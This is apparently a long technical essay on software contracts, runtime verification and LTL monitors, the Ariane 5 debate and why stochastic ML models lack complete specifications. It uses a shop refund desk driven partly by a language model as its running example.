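If `settle` calls `pay` to refund $200 on a $60 order, the precondition of `pay` fails and the blame falls on `settle`. But the bug may not be in `settle`, which only passed on the amount that `refund_amount` returned. If `refund_amount` has a postcondition that rules out this amount, the violation appears one step earlier and the blame falls on `refund_amount`. Blame thus identifies the component that broke a written condition, which may not be the one with the bug.

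*Does Blame Shifting Work?* (Lazarek, King and colleagues, 2020) studied how far the blamed component can be from the faulty one. In one example, a program that lists prime numbers had a bug planted in `sift`, the function that should discard multiples of a given number, so the program gave 4 as the second prime. Only the finished list had a contract that required primes, so the system blamed the definition of the list. Adding a precise contract to an intermediate function shifted the blame to that function, and adding one to `sift` shifted it to the actual bug. On a collection of programs in the language Racket, shifting blame by adding precise contracts found the faulty component in most cases. It failed in some because Racket's contract language couldn't express the condition that would have exposed the bug.

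Blame is even less useful when the component is a language model. A $200 refund on a $60 order still shows that the model's reply broke the postcondition, but there is no faulty line of code to correct.

### Replacing one component with another

In an object-oriented language, one class can inherit from another and redefine its routines. A caller may then be using the new version without knowing that it exists. Meyer treats this as subcontracting, and a subcontractor has to honour the original contract. The new version may weaken the precondition and strengthen the postcondition, but not the reverse:

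- old precondition ⇒ new precondition
- new postcondition ⇒ old postcondition

Suppose a new version of `refund_amount` also requires the email to be in English. `settle` was written for the old contract, so it passes on an email in Portuguese, which that contract allowed. Or suppose a new version may add the cost of return postage, so that it ensures only `amount ≤ order.total + postage`. It returns $65 on a $60 order, and `settle` passes this to `pay`. The precondition of `pay` fails, and the programmer of `settle` gets the blame even though `settle` has not changed.

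A version that accepts more orders, or that also rounds each refund to whole cents while staying within the total, can't cause this problem. Eiffel enforces the rule through its syntax. In a redefined routine, the programmer writes `require else` and `ensure then`, and Eiffel joins the new precondition to the old one with "or" and the new postcondition to the old one with "and".

The language model from the start is also a replacement for `refund_amount`. Its unadjusted reply could be any number, so it doesn't guarantee the postcondition. If the programmer raises negative replies to zero and lowers excessive ones to the order total, the replacement is legitimate and can't cause any error in `settle` that the contract rules out. The contract doesn't cover whether the customer should have got $20 or $60.

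Liskov and Wing, in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994), propose that any property a caller can prove about all objects of type T should also be true of objects of any subtype S. Ordinary type checking is too weak to ensure this. A stack returns the newest element and a queue the oldest, but both may have routines called `put` and `get` with the same types of arguments, so a type checker could accept either in place of the other.

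However, a stack is a proper subtype of a bag, a collection whose `get` may return any element. Liskov and Wing show this with a function that maps each stack to a bag by discarding the order of its elements. Under this mapping, "returns the newest element" implies "returns some element", as the rule for postconditions requires.

Liskov and Wing also found that rules for individual routines aren't enough when several programs share an object. Suppose the shop keeps a register of approvals, with routines to add an approval and to look one up, and callers rely on approvals being permanent. A new kind of register keeps both routines unchanged and adds a third, `withdraw`. Every old precondition and postcondition still holds, but an approval that a caller looked up a minute ago may since have been withdrawn. Liskov and Wing therefore let a type include a constraint on its history, such as "an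 approval once present stays present", which every routine of every subtype must respect, including new ones. The register with `withdraw` violates this constraint, so it isn't a subtype.

### Functions as arguments

Many languages let a program pass one function to another. For example, a shop's software might pass its refund rule to a general settlement routine. A contract on a function passed as an argument is harder to check, because Rice's theorem rules out a general test of what a function will return.

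Findler and Felleisen (2002), in *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions*, wait until somebody actually calls the function. They use a function g with this contract:

(integer above 9 → integer from 0 to 99) → integer from 0 to 99

The part in brackets describes g's argument, a function f. If g calls f with 0, g is at fault, even though "above 9" looks like a precondition and g is the component that somebody else called. If g calls f with 10 and gets −10 back, whoever passed f to g is at fault. In both cases the blame goes to the party that supplied the bad value. In general, g is responsible for a condition that is to the left of an even number of arrows, and g's caller is responsible if the number is odd. "Above 9" is to the left of two arrows, and the condition on f's result is to the left of one.

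A contract system may detect a violation long after the call that caused it. In DrScheme, a programming environment, extensions register functions that build panels for the preferences window. The environment stores these functions and runs them only when a user opens the window. The contract system must therefore record which extension supplied each function.

### Rescue, retry and recovery blocks

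A routine can also fail because a network connection drops or memory runs out. Meyer uses "failure" for any run of a routine that doesn't fulfil its contract. An exception means that one strategy for fulfilling the contract hasn't worked, but another still might.

An Eiffel routine may have a `rescue` clause, which runs after an exception. If the clause reaches its end, the routine fails and its caller gets an exception. If the clause executes `retry`, the body of the routine starts again. Either way, the clause must first restore the class invariant, and before a `retry` the precondition must hold too. Meyer does not allow a routine to miss its contract and return normally, as the square-root routine did.

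Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* has an example that tries up to 100 times to send a message over an unreliable line, then reports failure. Retrying makes sense here because the line may recover. A deterministic routine that restarts from the same state, with nothing outside it changed, will fail in the same way, so its `rescue` clause has to change something, such as a variable that sends the body down a different branch.

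A routine that makes random choices may succeed on a second attempt from the same state. If each attempt fails independently with probability 0.2, three in a row fail with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. This figure applies only if a check recognises every failure and the attempts are independent. Independence is doubtful for a language model that tends to misread a particular email.

Recovery blocks, which Brian Randell described in 1975, try a different implementation instead. The program saves its state, runs the primary version and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, it restores the saved state and runs an alternate version. The refund desk could try the language model first, then `first_amount_in`, and finally hand the email to a member of staff.

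Meyer thought that restoring the initial state was impractical wherever efficiency mattered. For a refund calculation it takes almost no work, since the email and the order haven't changed. But the state can't be restored if the first version has already sent the money, so the acceptance test has to come before any action that the program can't undo. The scheme also catches only the errors that the test detects. If the test checks only that the refund lies between zero and the order total, it accepts a $60 refund for a customer who asked for $20, and the alternate never runs.

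### Assumptions and guarantees over whole runs

Preconditions and postconditions describe single calls. For a rule about the order of events, such as approval before payment, one can write a contract over traces. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of traces. A contains the traces on which the component's surroundings behave as its author assumed, and G those on which the component does what it should. If M is the set of traces that the component allows, M meets the contract when each of its traces lies in G or outside A:

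M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

Here ¬A is the set of traces not in A. When the assumption fails, the component may do anything and still meet its contract.

Two components that run together produce only traces that both allow, so the combined system is M₁ ∩ M₂. To combine their contracts, first replace each Gᵢ with Gᵢ ∪ ¬Aᵢ. This makes no difference to which components meet the contract, and it means that M₁ ⊆ G₁ and M₂ ⊆ G₂. The combined contract is then:

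- G = G₁ ∩ G₂
- A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The guarantee follows from M₁ ∩ M₂ ⊆ G₁ ∩ G₂. The second half of A contains traces that can't occur if both components meet their contracts, so including them is safe. Including them means the surroundings need to supply only what the two components don't supply to each other.

At the refund desk, `refund_amount` assumes that the order total isn't negative and guarantees an amount between zero and the total. `pay` assumes an amount in that range and an earlier approval, and guarantees that the customer receives exactly that amount. Together, they need to assume only a non-negative total and an earlier approval, because `refund_amount` guarantees that the amount is in the range `pay` requires.

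This works because the reliance runs in one direction. Suppose instead that a model guarantees reasonable refunds as long as a reviewer catches its bad ones, and the reviewer guarantees to catch bad refunds as long as the model proposes mostly reasonable ones. On a day when both fail, each has met its contract, because each one's assumption was false. The formula correctly places that day's trace outside A, since the trace is in G₁ and G₂ but not in A₁ or A₂, so the combined contract guarantees nothing about it. A proof that took both guarantees as given, without checking their assumptions, would have missed this.

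### The Ariane 5 dispute

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 37 seconds after launch, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) is the official inquiry board's report. The unit that measured the rocket's attitude and movement converted a value called the horizontal bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The value was too large, so the conversion caused an exception. The specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any exception. A backup unit with identical software had already shut down one 72-millisecond cycle earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

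The software came from Ariane 4. Its engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80%, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off, but it continued into the flight because of an old requirement about interrupted countdowns.

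Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, blamed the crash on the reuse of a component without a specification. They argued that the conversion routine should have had the precondition `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`, and that with such contracts the crash would "probably" not have happened. They conceded that the checks would most likely have been off during the flight. Tests with the checks on might have found the error, but they relied mainly on reviewers to find it by comparing every call with the precondition.

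Ken Garlington, who wrote flight-control software for fighter aircraft, disagreed. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, first objects to the proposed precondition. It belongs to a routine that converts one integer to another, but the error occurred in converting a floating-point number to an integer, before the routine could have checked anything. The precondition also sets no lower limit, although a large negative number would have caused the same exception. If two experts could get the assertion wrong with the inquiry's report in front of them, the original programmers might have too.

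His more serious objection is that reviewers needed the Ariane 5 trajectory to see that the precondition would fail, and the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification. Assertions wouldn't have helped in the tests either, since nobody ran the real unit on that trajectory. If the checks had been on during the flight, the violated precondition would have raised an exception, and the specification would still have required the unit to shut down.

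Garlington has the better case on the word "probably". Lions found that a ground test with simulated signals for the Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the fault, with or without contracts. Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, remarked that almost any extra care in this area would have prevented the crash, and Jézéquel replied that contracts were neither sufficient nor necessary. Jézéquel did consider it necessary to check a component's specification before using the component in a new setting.

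That more modest claim has good support. Lions also noted that the unit's specification didn't state the operating limits that followed from its design, and that stating them would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld (1998) classed the fault as a requirements error and thought Jézéquel and Meyer's argument was mistaken, but he came close to their conclusion because he considered it good practice to write down the permitted range of data.

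Jézéquel and Meyer didn't fault the engineers for omitting the check, because the analysis behind that decision had reached the right conclusion for Ariane 4. Lions, however, found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. As an assume-guarantee contract, the engineers' conclusion holds only if A contains just the Ariane 4 trajectories. The Ariane 5 trajectory was outside A, so the unit met this unwritten contract even though it shut down. Somebody would have had to compare A with the new trajectory to notice the problem, but the unit's specification included neither.

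## Checking assertions and event sequences at run time

To check a contract while a program runs, a tool has to turn the contract's conditions into ordinary code. *A Practical Approach to Programming With Assertions* (Rosenblum, 1995) describes APP, a tool Rosenblum built for this at AT&T Bell Laboratories. APP reads a C program with assertions in its comments and produces a C program that checks those assertions as it runs.

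### How an assertion executes

In notation close to APP's, the shop's payment routine might carry two conditions:

```
pay(order, amount)
    assume   amount ≤ order.total
    promise  order.refunded = (in order.refunded) + amount
```

`assume` marks a precondition and `promise` a postcondition. The word `in` does the same job as Eiffel's `old` and refers to a value at the start of the call. APP would turn this into roughly the following code:

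```
pay(order, amount)
    saved := order.refunded
    if not (amount ≤ order.total) then report a violation
    ... the original body ...
    if not (order.refunded = saved + amount) then report a violation
```

The copy has to be made first because the body overwrites the old value. APP replaces any early `return` in the body with a jump to the final check, which the program would otherwise skip. If the program reaches the data through a pointer (an address in memory), copying the pointer preserves only the address. The body may still change the contents, so the programmer has to ask explicitly for a copy of them.

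When a condition is false, APP by default prints a message with the kind of assertion, the file, the line and the function. Programmers can attach their own code instead, for example to print the values involved. C's built-in `assert` aborts the program. A message is enough while the shop is testing `pay`, but a live system should stop at the failed precondition, before any money moves. Stopping at a failed postcondition can't prevent the payment, because the body has already sent it.

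Each APP assertion has a severity level, and whoever starts the program chooses how many levels to check. Level 0 turns off all checks without recompiling. A compiler setting can remove C's own assertions from a program, so an assertion must not contain code the program needs in order to work. *Assert Use in GitHub Projects* (Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues, 2015) reproduces a bug fix in the MySQL database that follows this rule. The fix restarts a transaction and stores the result on one line, then asserts on the next line that the result is zero. If the restart had been inside the assertion, a version compiled without checks would never have restarted the transaction.

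Programmers usually switch checks off for speed, but how much a check slows a program depends on its condition. In one system of about 12,000 lines, Rosenblum's checks made the executable 3.7% larger and caused no noticeable slowdown. But his postcondition for a sorting routine searches the output for each input element. For 10,000 elements, that can take 100 million comparisons, far more than a good sorting algorithm needs.

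### What a check cannot express

The sorting postcondition is also weaker than it looks. It requires the output to be in order and to contain every input element, but it does not check how often each element occurs, so a routine that turns 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3 passes. A programmer can fix this condition, but some other conditions have no executable version.

APP translates "for all" and "there exists" into loops, so they can range only over finite sets, and in practice only over fairly small ones. A loop cannot go through all possible emails, so a check on the refund limit replaces "for every email" with "for this email". If a programmer forgets the `min` in `refund_amount`, the check still passes for every customer who asks for no more than they paid, perhaps for months, and fails on the first email that claims $200 for a $60 order. Whether the checks pass therefore depends on the amounts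 customers claim as well as on the code.

A check is also limited to facts the program can observe. `pay` can test whether the bank's server replied "accepted", but not whether the customer has the money, and no variable records whether a mug arrived chipped. A function that runs forever never reaches its postcondition check, so that check can't fail.

Some conditions concern more than one run. For example, the shop may want the same email and order always to produce the same refund, which a language model on a shared server often fails to do even at temperature zero. It takes at least two runs to violate this condition. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* uses the term "hyperproperties" for conditions on sets of traces. To check this one, the shop would have to keep its old emails and refunds and compare new ones with them.

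### Faults that assertions caught

Rosenblum's evidence comes from Yeast, the 12,000-line system mentioned above, which carries out actions when specified events occur. He wrote one half of it, with 116 assertions, and a colleague wrote the other half with none. After they released Yeast to other people at AT&T, 19 faults came to light:

| What happened | Faults |
|---|---|
| An assertion exposed the fault | 8 |
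| An assertion could have exposed it, but nobody had written one | 6 |
| A separate tool for memory errors found it | 2 |
| Detection needed features APP lacked, such as rules about the order of events | 3 |

Eight of 19 faults is a respectable yield for checks that take so little effort. But Rosenblum was assessing his own tool on his own system, and he judged in hindsight which missing assertions would have worked. The assertions evidently helped him find faults, but his half of the code, which had them, contained ten of the 19 faults, no fewer than the other half.

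Assertions have also performed well in experiments with planted errors. In one that Casalnuovo and colleagues cite, Java's built-in checks found 11% of the planted errors, and assertions found 53% of the rest. However, planted errors are small changes to correct code and may be easier to detect than errors caused by a programmer's misunderstanding.

### Assertions and defect counts

If assertions expose faults early, code that contains them might have fewer defects in the long run. Casalnuovo and colleagues looked for this effect in the 100 most popular C and C++ projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They kept the 69 projects that had added at least ten assertions and excluded test files. They then counted the assertions and bug fixes in each function, identifying fixes by words such as "bug" and "fix" in programmers' descriptions of their changes.

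Longer functions have more bugs and more assertions, and so do functions that many people have worked on. The group therefore used a statistical model that controls for function length and number of developers. One part of the model covers whether a function has any bug fixes, and the other covers how many it has beyond the first. Assertions showed a small benefit in the first part and almost none in the second.

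The group then discovered that its software had often credited changes to the wrong function. Git, the system that stores a project's history, labels each block of changes with the nearest function name above it, so the lines of a new function were credited to the function above it. *Replication of Assert Use in GitHub Projects* repeated the analysis on the same projects with a better tool, and the association changed sign.

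Kochhar and Lo (2017), in *Revisiting assert use in GitHub projects*, applied the original method to 185 Java projects of the Apache Foundation and again found a small benefit. They extracted function names with the same git command as the first C and C++ study, so the same labelling error may affect their figures. *Assert Use and Defectiveness in Industrial Code* (2021) examined two commercial telecom systems in Java and found only limited evidence that methods with assertions have fewer defects. It covered only test classes, which the GitHub studies had excluded. Assertions in test classes compare a result with the expected one.

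| Study | Code | Association with assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Casalnuovo and colleagues, original | 69 C and C++ projects | Odds of any bug fix about 8% lower per assertion |
| Casalnuovo and colleagues, replication | The same 69 projects | Odds about 3% higher per assertion |
| Kochhar and Lo | 185 Java projects | Odds about 3% lower per assertion |
| *Assert Use and Defectiveness in Industrial Code* | Test classes of two Java systems | Only limited evidence of fewer defects |

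All the GitHub associations are statistically significant, but almost any difference would be in a sample of around a million functions or more. The share of the variation in bug fixes that assertions account for is a better guide. The original paper put this share at about 1%, but its figures give 884 out of 1,119,728 units of deviance (the model's measure of unexplained variation), or 0.08%. The number of developers accounted for more than a hundred times as much. In the replication, the share for assertions fell to about 0.015%, and the group concluded that there was "no evidence" of an effect on defects in general.

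Even the direction of such a small association is hard to interpret. Two effects make assertions look harmful. An assertion that works exposes a bug, and the fix then counts against the function. Programmers also add assertions because of bugs. Casalnuovo and colleagues read 96 bug fixes in Linux and MySQL that had added assertions, and could connect the assertion to the bug in 48 of them. But assertions could also look more helpful than they are, because people who add them to a function tend to have written more of it. In the Java projects, they had made a median of 50% of the function's changes, compared with 33% for other contributors, so their functions might have had fewer bugs anyway.

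None of these studies assigned assertions at random, so none can settle whether assertions prevent defects. Their results do make it unlikely that assertions greatly affect the number of recorded bug fixes. This is compatible with the results from Yeast, because an assertion can save hours of searching for a fault without changing how many faults developers eventually fix.

### Rules about the order of events

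APP missed three of the faults in Yeast because it could only test conditions at a single point in the program. The shop's approval rule is hard to check for the same reason. A programmer can record each approval in a variable and test it before paying, but has to design this bookkeeping by hand for every rule. With a logic for traces, the programmer can state the rule and have the bookkeeping generated from it.

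The usual choice is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977. Its formulas are true or false at a point in a trace:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next point |
| F p | p is true now or at some later point |
| G p | p is true now and at every later point |
| p U q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every point until then |
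| p W q | p U q is true, or p stays true forever |

"No refund before approval" becomes ¬pay W approve, which reads "no payment until an approval". The formula uses the weaker operator W because the shop may refuse the refund. U would also require an approval at some point.

LTL describes infinite traces, but a running program has only produced the beginning of one. If no payment and no approval has occurred yet, it would be misleading to call the rule satisfied, since the next event might break it. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts:

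- true, if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the formula
- false, if no possible continuation satisfies it
- inconclusive, if some continuations satisfy it and others don't

Leucker and Schallhart describe two requirements behind these definitions. A monitor must not give a verdict that later events could overturn, and it must give a verdict as soon as later events can no longer change it.

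For the approval rule, the monitor needs three states. Each row below shows where it goes from one state when an event arrives:

| State | Verdict | On `approve` | On `pay` | On anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | inconclusive | Approved | Violated | Waiting |
| Approved | true | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Violated | false | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The monitor starts in the waiting state. Here it reads two traces that contain the same four events in different orders:

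| Step | First trace | Verdict | Second trace | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | email arrives | inconclusive | email arrives | inconclusive |
| 2 | look up order | inconclusive | look up order | inconclusive |
| 3 | `approve` | true | `pay` | false |
| 4 | `pay` | true | `approve` | false |

The approval at step 4 of the second trace does not change the result, because the rule concerns the order of events. The monitor could have stopped reading at step 3 in both traces.

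One can draw this table by hand, but Bauer and colleagues give a method that works for any LTL formula. It builds one automaton that accepts the infinite traces satisfying the formula and another that accepts those violating it. After each event, the monitor checks which of the two could still accept some continuation. The verdict is true if only the first could, and false if only the second could. The method then combines the two automata into one machine and merges states that behave alike. In their example, a C++ program must not start a thread before it has finished initialising, and merging reduces the four states to the same three as in the shop's monitor.

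In the worst case, the size of the monitor grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. This seems to matter little in practice, since when the group tried the method on a public collection of specifications from real projects, the monitors generally had about as many states as the formulas had symbols.

The shop's formula is still too simple for a real refund desk. It ignores order numbers, so an approval for one order would permit a payment for another. The software therefore has to run a separate copy of the monitor for each order and send each event to the right copy. Nor does the formula allow for the manager who withdraws an approval. For that the shop can add a second condition:

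G(withdraw → (¬pay W approve))

After a withdrawal, no payment may be made until a new approval. The monitor for both conditions together never gives the verdict "true", because an approval could always be withdrawn later and a payment made anyway. It alternates between two inconclusive states, one where a payment is allowed and one where a payment would produce the verdict "false".

### Checking one trace without seeing inside

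Model checking is an automatic way of proving that every run of a system satisfies a formula. It takes a model of the system, usually one with finitely many states, and searches all of its runs for a violation. This becomes difficult because the number of states grows quickly. A system with 30 independent yes-or-no settings has about a billion combinations, and each further setting doubles the number. By contrast, the monitor for the approval rule only stores which of three states it is in, however complicated the refund software is, and does one table lookup per event.

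Leucker and Schallhart compare the computational complexity of run-time checking and model checking. Checking whether a finite automaton accepts one given sequence takes memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. Model checking involves deciding whether everything one automaton accepts is also accepted by another, which is PSPACE-complete. No known algorithm for such problems runs in polynomial time in the worst case.

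Model checking also needs an accurate model of the system, which may not exist. Leucker and Schallhart give the example of a library supplied without source code and with only a vague description. A monitor needs no model, because it reads only the events. The table for the approval rule would be the same if a language model chose when to call `pay`, although nobody could search all the runs of that language model. A monitor can check tool calls this way because every call passes through ordinary software that can record it.

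The monitor depends on receiving the right events in the right order. If an employee can also send refunds through the bank's website, those payments never reach the monitor. If approvals and payments come from different servers, differences between the servers' clocks may put the events in the wrong order. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* describes tools that insert the recording code automatically, for example before every call to a function with a given name. The extra code slows the program, and the change in timing can occasionally make a bug disappear during debugging.

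The shop also has to decide when the monitor reads the events. A monitor that reads the day's log every evening doesn't slow the refund desk, but it finds an unapproved payment only after the money has gone. A monitor that runs alongside the program without delaying it may also find the payment a little late. The monitor can catch the payment in time only if the program waits at each relevant event until the monitor has processed it.

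### Rules that never get a verdict

The approval rule is a safety property, so any violation shows up in some finite part of the trace, and a monitor that sees all the events will report it. The formula F approve, "an approval comes sooner or later", is a liveness property, which means that every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. The monitor can report "true" when an approval arrives but can never report "false", because the approval might still come.

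A rule that many shops would want is that every request is eventually answered:

G(request → F answer)

Suppose three requests have come in and the shop has answered all of them. The rule holds if no more requests arrive, but it fails if a fourth arrives and the shop never answers it. If one request is open, the shop may still answer it. The same reasoning applies to any finite trace, so the generated monitor has a single state and always reports "inconclusive".

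Such formulas are common. Of the 97 usable LTL formulas in the collection that Bauer and colleagues tried, 43 produced a monitor of this kind. Many of them were presumably written for model checking, which can handle infinite traces.

A deadline often solves the problem. "Every request gets an answer within three days" is a safety property, since the trace shows a violation as soon as the third day ends without an answer. The monitor then needs a clock, and Bauer and colleagues extend their method to a version of LTL with time limits. A deadline is probably also closer to what the shop meant, since few customers would wait indefinitely. For a log that has already ended, the shop can ask whether any request is still open. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* describes monitors with additional verdicts for this purpose, such as "currently false".

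Bauer and colleagues call a formula monitorable if a definite verdict remains possible after every finite trace. All safety properties and some others are monitorable, but a monitor may still never reach a verdict. If the shop had used U instead of W, its rule would have required an approval at some point. An order that nobody ever approves or pays would then break the rule, but the monitor would never report it. The two formulas produce the same monitor because they differ only on traces where neither event ever occurs.

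### Stopping a run before it breaks a rule

A monitor that makes the program wait can prevent a violation as well as report it. If `pay` is the next event and the monitor is still in the waiting state, it can stop the run before the payment goes out. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) determined which rules such a mechanism can enforce. According to *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of slides covering this result, the mechanism must get control at every relevant event, be able to block the event, and be safe from tampering. It must also decide from the run so far, without knowing what the program would do next.

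Schneider proved that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties. To enforce a rule, it must stop every run that would break the rule, and do so after finitely many events. It can stop a run only when every continuation would break the rule, because otherwise it might cut off an acceptable run. Every violation must therefore show up in a finite part of the trace, which is the definition of a safety property.

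The theorem doesn't imply that every safety property can be enforced in practice. The three-day deadline for answering a customer is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the program, because time still passes and the customer still has no answer. The monitor can remind the staff on the second day, which may help.

Monitors with more powers than Schneider assumed can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. Suppose every payment must eventually be followed by an entry in the accounts. If a monitor can only stop the run, there is no right time to stop it, because the entry may still come. A monitor that can hold events back could delay the payment until the program issues the entry and then release both, so that no payment goes out without an entry. This works only if the program can continue without the bank's reply to the delayed payment.

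The approval rule doesn't require any payment to go through, so a monitor that blocked every payment would enforce it perfectly, and no customer would ever get a refund. Similarly, a program that loops forever satisfies every postcondition in Hoare's sense.

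## Why a stochastic model rarely has a complete specification

Hoare opened his 1969 paper with the claim that all the properties of a program can in principle be deduced from its text. A neural network's text is a short program that multiplies and adds, plus a file of learned numbers. From this text one could, in principle, deduce the exact probability of each refund for a given email. Deducing whether a refund is right would also require a statement of which refunds are right, which the shop doesn't have.

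Such statements are missing, according to Christian Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), because people turn to machine learning for lack of a specification. Usually the problem is too complex or nobody knows the rules. Kästner's example is a function that takes a radiology image and a patient's age and returns whether the image shows signs of cancer. The function's name and argument types are easy to write, but no programmer can list the conditions on the pixels that make "yes" the right answer. A full postcondition would have to contain those conditions, and anyone who knew them could program the function directly.

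That last step has a gap, because a postcondition only has to recognise a right answer, which may be much easier than finding one. Nobody had a rule for producing the proofs about the 123 open-source libraries, but a proof checker could verify them, so Claude's task had a complete specification. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar exception for networks trained to sort lists, since the usual specification of sorting applies to them. The argument holds only where people also can't write down how to check an answer, as when deciding whether an image shows cancer or whether a refund is fair.

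The training examples can be seen as a very incomplete specification. Ten thousand old emails, each with the refund that staff paid, specify the correct refund only for those emails. Another view, which Kästner considers, is that the trained model is itself the specification. Every output is then correct by definition, and one only needs to verify that the server runs the model faithfully.

### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

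A model's test results are weak evidence of how it will handle inputs unlike those in the test, so its natural precondition is "the email resembles the training data". Seshia and colleagues point out that many theoretical guarantees in machine learning rest on this assumption, and that only a probabilistic language can express it. Even a very odd email may be a rare draw from the same distribution as the training data, so no single email violates the precondition for certain.

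Software can flag unusual inputs, but this checks how plausible an input is, not whether the model handles it correctly. In one of Kästner's examples, a supermarket camera recognises cucumbers reliably until a local farmer delivers an heirloom variety that looks quite different. The right answers can also change while the inputs stay the same. If the shop starts to refund return postage, the same emails require larger refunds, and no test of the emails can detect the change.

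Suppose the model also writes a one-line summary for the employee who approves the refund, with the postcondition that the summary is faithful to the email. A programmer could check that the summary is shorter than the email and that every amount in it appears in the email. For the email "I paid $60 and would like $20 back", the summary "Paid $20, wants $60 back" passes both checks. More checks would catch more errors, but "faithful" has no executable definition, so the programmer could not tell when the list of checks was complete.

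Postconditions for ordinary code are often incomplete too, such as Rosenblum's for sorting. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) cites one that a language model wrote for a function meant to return the largest prime factor of n. It requires only that the result divide n, so a function that always returns 1 would pass. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) found that even the best models write correct postconditions much more often than complete ones. A reader can see what the sorting and prime-factor postconditions omit by comparing them with complete ones, but the summary has no complete postcondition to compare against.

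*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a second network, called a specification network, to supply the missing definition. For a network that turns camera pictures into driving commands, the second network could recognise stop signs, and the specification would be "if the second network detects a stop sign, the first must slow down". This is precise enough for a proof, but the proof only covers the pictures in which the second network detects a stop sign, and there is still no specification for checking whether those are the pictures that contain one. The paper suggests that regulators might supply reference networks, which would at least give everyone the same standard.

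Invariants carry over best to stochastic models, because they usually concern data that ordinary software keeps. For example, the code that updates an order's record can enforce `order.refunded ≤ order.total` whatever the model returns.

### A wrong answer that breaks no promise

In Meyer's method, a violated postcondition means a bug in the component. Suppose a vendor promises that its model gets 95% of refunds right, and the model pays $60 to a customer who asked for $20. The refund is wrong, but the vendor has still kept its promise, which allows one wrong refund in twenty. If errors are independent, a model that is right exactly 95% of the time makes at least one error in 64% of batches of twenty refunds (1 − 0.95²⁰).

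A long run of errors would be evidence against the vendor. The vendor could reply that the shop's emails differ from the ones in its tests and so, in effect, that the caller violated a precondition. Since there is no exact test for that precondition, no single email can settle the dispute.

Fixing the random seed wouldn't supply the missing specification. Most of the models Kästner discusses are deterministic, and he writes that "the issue is the lack of a specification, not statistical noise."

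### Properties of sets of runs

"Right 95% of the time" is a precise requirement, but it applies to all the model's runs together. The specifications in earlier sections were mostly trace properties, which require a system's set of possible traces R to be a subset of the permitted traces Φ (R ⊆ Φ), so a single bad trace violates them. In 2010 Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider defined a wider class, the hyperproperties. As *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) summarises the definition, a hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if R ∈ H. Each member of H is one permitted system. A trace property Φ corresponds to the hyperproperty whose members are all the subsets of Φ.

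An error rate is not a trace property. To see why, suppose the shop receives 100 different emails, all equally often, and a deterministic model may get at most five of them wrong. Assume some set Φ expressed this rule.

- A model that is wrong only on the first email is permitted, so the trace with that error must be in Φ.
- A model that is wrong only on the second email is permitted too, so that error must also be in Φ, and likewise for all 100 emails.
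- A model that is wrong on every email then produces only traces in Φ, so Φ permits it.

No such Φ can exist, because the rule forbids the last model.

When a model samples from its full distribution, even R cannot distinguish an excellent model from a useless one, because it contains every string for both. Each trace also needs a probability, and Seshia and colleagues accordingly class fairness as a hyperproperty "of a probabilistic nature".

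Calibration is another property of this kind. A model that outputs a confidence level with each refund is calibrated if 80% of the refunds with a confidence of 80% are right, and likewise for every other level. Whether a single refund is right or wrong, the result doesn't contradict a confidence of 80%.

Equal treatment has several definitions, and Seshia and colleagues describe three. Demographic parity requires the same probability of a given decision in each group, for example among customers who write in Portuguese and those who write in English. Individual fairness requires similar outputs for similar inputs. These two definitions can conflict. If the Portuguese-speaking customers order more glassware and receive more of it broken, equal refund rates would mean treating identical complaints differently. A counterfactual definition requires that the decision would have been the same if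 the customer had belonged to another group. Applying it takes a causal model of what else would have been different.

Some hyperproperties are far easier to test because two runs can refute them:

| Requirement | What can show a violation |
|---|---|
| The refund is within the order total | One run |
| The same email and order always get the same refund | Two runs |
| A larger claim never gets a smaller refund, all else being equal | Two runs |
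| 95% of refunds are right | Many runs, with some risk of a wrong conclusion |
| Stated confidence is calibrated | Many runs, with the same risk |
| Both language groups get refunds equally often | Many runs, with the same risk |

### Fitness instead of correctness

Kästner concludes that people should stop calling models correct or buggy and ask whether a model is good enough for its purpose. Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks a program against its specification, from validation, which checks whether it meets its users' needs. A model without a specification can only be validated. Kästner compares training a model to drawing up requirements, because an analyst infers general rules from interviews much as a learning algorithm infers them from data.

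A high score doesn't show that a model is fit for use. If one in 2,000 people screened has cancer, a program that always answers "no" is right more than 99.9% of the time but misses everyone who has it. Whoever judges the model has to decide which errors matter and how much.

*Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) objects that people often know some requirements before they collect any data, and that dangerous surprises tend to violate those requirements. One of its examples is a set of supposed Covid-19 detectors that had learned to tell adults from children. Such a model can score well on test data in which most sick patients are adults and most healthy ones are children. A tester who had written down "age alone must not change the result" would have had a reason to check for this.

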